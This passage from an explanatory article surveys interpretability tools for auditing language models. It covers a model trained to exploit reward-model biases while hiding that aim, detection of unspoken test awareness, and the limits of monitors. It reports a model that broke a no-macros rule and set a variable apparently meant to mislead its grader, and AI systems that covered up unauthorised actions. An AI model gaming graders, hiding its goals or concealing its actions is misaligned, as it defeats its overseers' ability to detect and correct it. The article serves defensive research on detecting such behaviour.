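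A larger model might do better, as Hao hopes, but the design has a more basic limit. The state before the first layer contains only the current token's embedding, so the change across the whole model is nearly the same as the final state. Measuring the change across fewer layers would be more informative. Even then, Δ is only the total change, and different computations can produce the same total, so a perfect description of Δ would include what the layers changed but not how they changed it.

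### What is wrong with this model?

An auditor often begins without knowing why a model behaves oddly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an existing test case, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes and avoids advising people to see a doctor. To succeed, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned that these habits exploit documented errors in reward models, rather than just list the habits.

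The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In different runs, it could talk to the model, use an NLA, use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or search the training data. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won between 12 and 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found descriptions that connected the habit to known biases of reward models. The SAE produced a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the aim behind adding it, and it didn't reliably help in any setting. Earlier agents had succeeded with an SAE when its training data included the invented documents, but here both the SAE and the NLA were trained on generic text.

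The comparison isn't entirely even, because the NLA started as a copy of the suspect model and so already had the invented study in its weights. When its descriptions mention the study, the information may come from those weights instead of the activation. This matters less than usual here, because the audit aimed to find out what the suspect model had learned, and the information comes from that model either way. But a description isn't good evidence of what the model's activations represented when it added the chocolate.

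The researchers also knew which part of the model to examine, because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle. They trained the NLA and SAE there. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through, the usual choice for Claude models, often mentioned individual habits but never the reward model. An auditor without the earlier work would probably have chosen the wrong layer. The grader may also have helped slightly, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended its rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, though they checked it against their own grades on 22 reports.

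Even so, a 13 percent success rate can be useful if the auditor can run the agent many times. Ten independent runs would include at least one success about 75 percent of the time, compared with at most 26 percent at the lower rate. The auditor would still have to recognise the correct report among about nine wrong ones.

When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they usually searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. NLAs didn't help there and were almost a distraction. Agents did worse when they could search all the training data, because they expected the problem to come from later training and searched that data instead. NLAs did help in that setting. They didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found, so they mainly helped agents connect habits to a cause.

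#### Comparing a model with its original

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy and the original is available, an auditor can subtract the original's activation from the copy's on the same text. For example, if the original's activation is (3, 1) and the copy's is (3, 2), the difference is (0, 1). The subtraction removes what the two models share and leaves what fine-tuning changed.

No NLA had been trained on differences between activations, so *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, from October 2026, first tests whether one can describe the result of adding and subtracting activations. The researchers used word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and looked for "queen" in the description. When the activations were taken at the words themselves, the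 descriptions included the target word 80 to 87 percent of the time and almost never included the subtracted one. The target still appeared 77 to 82 percent of the time in analogies where descriptions of the activation for "woman", or its equivalent, never included it when that activation was used alone.

They then looked for secret words in models fine-tuned to hide them. The best tokens to examine were usually in the fixed text that opens every conversation, before the user's prompt. An auditor can therefore find the word without thinking of the right question or letting the model generate anything. A control showed that some successes were false, because the NLAs mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", whatever the secret was.

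Bad behaviour was harder to find than a word. The researchers gave an AI agent evidence about three models that had learned to give harmful advice and graded its account of their training from 1 to 5. One of the methods, the Activation Difference Lens, combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering, all applied to the difference vector. A control agent had no access to activations but could send both models up to five prompts:

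| Fine-tuned on | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports advice | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The Activation Difference Lens did best on average and needs no training. The NLA's descriptions tended to open with a genre, such as a blog article, and mention the subject of the bad advice only in passing. Because the genre appeared in nearly every description, the agent mistook it for the main finding. This fault is predictable, since the NLA was trained to reconstruct whole activations.

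Extra training helped one NLA considerably. The researchers rewarded NLAs for naming the secret words of six models, then tested them on models left out of that training. The share of descriptions that named the secret rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.9 to 10.0 percent for Gemma-3-12B. But the reward requires known answers, which NLAs were meant to work without, and the Qwen NLA became less likely to mention that the model was concealing something.

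All this depends on the copy staying close to the original. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version trained on trillions more tokens. Comparing neurons directly avoids that problem because it needs no trained verbalizer. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some of their models had backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. They also found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge appeared only to hide it.

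### Does it think it is being tested?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Developers can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but it may also suspect one without writing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for these unwritten suspicions in Opus 4.6 by having an NLA describe 50 random tokens from each of its transcripts. They counted a transcript as aware if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions.

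Since nobody can observe what the model believes, the researchers checked whether the share of aware transcripts changed as expected under different conditions.

Anthropic first compared tests with real use. The rate of awareness was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic reports a rate of 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and 16 percent on a test of whether the model does damage while coding. On ordinary conversations from claude.ai, the rate was below 1 percent. It was 4 percent on internal coding sessions, but that was two transcripts out of 50, and both discussed how to design evaluations.

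The researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test using the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched prompt that didn't. They added this vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical activation's length. Steering towards the idea of a test raised the rate and steering away lowered it in all six evaluations, including tests of general knowledge and science in which the model had voiced no suspicion.

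The researchers had Claude rewrite test prompts to make them more realistic. For example, it turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Across 11 evaluations, the rate stayed the same or fell, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The direction of these changes is more informative than the percentages, which depend on the number of tokens sampled. If one description in a hundred mentions a test, a sample of 50 will include one about 40 percent of the time, and a sample of 100 will include one about 63 percent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare conditions.

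The NLA failed most clearly on the blackmail test. In it, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail him and voiced no suspicion, while the NLA's descriptions referred to "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Over the whole set, however, the NLA's descriptions indicated awareness of being tested less often than a grader found it by reading the model's words. This was partly because the random tokens mostly missed the passages where the model voiced suspicion, but even descriptions of tokens right beside those passages didn't mention a test.

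Text from activations is therefore a useful addition to a model's own words, but it can't replace them. A researcher could also ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test, but the model might work out the answer only when asked, or answer dishonestly. A probe avoids both problems, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that it might do as well as an NLA. Their steering vector could serve as a probe at every token, and comparing its results with the NLA's would be a natural next step.

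In a related case, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task during training without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called No_macro_used with the value "True". The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, although the model had written nothing about a grader or about misleading one. This interpretation is probably right, but a person reading the script could infer it from the variable's name, and so could a verbalizer that recovered that name from the activation.

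### Can every token be watched?

Laboratories generate far more text in training and use than anyone could read, so a monitor has to add little to the cost of running the model. For a model the size of Llama 3 8B, which needs about 8 billion multiplications to process one token, the readings compare roughly as follows:

| Reading of one activation | Multiplications | Compared with processing the token |
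|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 | One two-millionth |
| SAE with 131,072 features | 540 million | 7% |
| J-lens | 540 million | 7% |
| NLA description of 500 tokens | 4 trillion | 500 times as much |

Neurons take even less computation to monitor than a probe, since the model computes their activations anyway. SAEs might also be practical to run on every token, although someone would still have to decide which features matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule out running NLAs on every token of a large training run. Even their sample of 50 descriptions, which would cover half a percent of a 10,000-token transcript, requires generating 25,000 tokens, more than twice the transcript's length.

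Covering that whole transcript would take 10,000 graphs, one for each token. At 5 to 60 cents per graph, automatic labelling alone would cost $500 to $6,000, and someone would still have to read the results. Graphs are for investigating a particular answer that has already drawn attention.

It takes less compute to run probes on every token and generate text descriptions only where a probe flags something. If probes flag one token in 10,000, the descriptions add about 5 percent to the number of tokens processed. But a probe only detects what someone trained it to detect, so this approach misses anything unexpected in passages that no probe flags.

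### A change of priorities at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into readable components and describing how those components interact. Attribution graphs came out of that programme. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3) that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help safety researchers immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The main tasks are to monitor for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its root cause. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

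One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey cites the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra as evidence. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers need monitors that read activations.

The other main reason is a growing number of incidents. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators then have to find out what the model was "thinking", or what in its situation led it to act, and explain this to the public. A partial answer within days can be more useful to them than a complete account of a circuit.

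Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven colleagues, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to working on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, using experiments to measure progress.

Two leading teams have thus moved away from complete explanation as their main goal. The shift reflects how few cases graphs have explained so far and how urgently developers need answers about the rest. It isn't evidence that graphs are wrong about the cases they do explain.

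### The formats against the five tests

The table summarises how each format does on the five tests. The figures come from different models, so they show each format's rough strengths but can't be used to rank the formats.

| Format | Information kept | Readability | Faithfulness | Use in interventions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | All of it | None | Makes no claims | Copy it into another run | Storage only |
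| Direction or probe | One chosen property | High, if the label is right | Good on whether a property is present, not on whether the model uses it | Steer or ablate | Tiny per token, but a probe needs labelled examples |
| J-lens | A small but influential part | Lists of single words | Good on unspoken results; silence means little | Swap one concept for another | Low |
| SAE features | Much of it, with damaging errors | Depends on the labels | Labels are often too broad | Steer or switch off features | Low per token, after training |
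| Attribution graph | What influenced one output, with gaps | Low without labels and grouping | Fair on nearby effects, worse over many layers | Predicts what to change | High for every prompt |
| Self-report | Whatever the model writes | Very high | Varies widely from test to test | Edit the written reasoning | Almost nothing |
| NLA description | FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 in Claude models | High, but cluttered | Better on themes than on details | Edit the text; worked about half the time on the couplet | Very high per token |
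| Activation oracle | The answer to one question | Very high | Often vague or invented | Use its answers to adjust the target | Moderate per answer |

Investigators often begin with text and then check it with another format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions over many tokens, look for a recurring theme and compare the descriptions with the transcript to catch obvious inventions. They then turn the theme into a testable claim. If the model had already worked out 491, there should be a feature for that answer before the tool call, which a graph can show. If the model plans to end the line with "rabbit", steering the state at the line break towards "mouse" should change the ending.

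The check also needs a control, because in the mathematics test a vector from an unrelated problem sometimes corrected Gemma's answer. This sequence can only test what the text mentions. An investigator who began with the descriptions in Denamganaï's experiments would not have known to check for the hint that a probe could detect.
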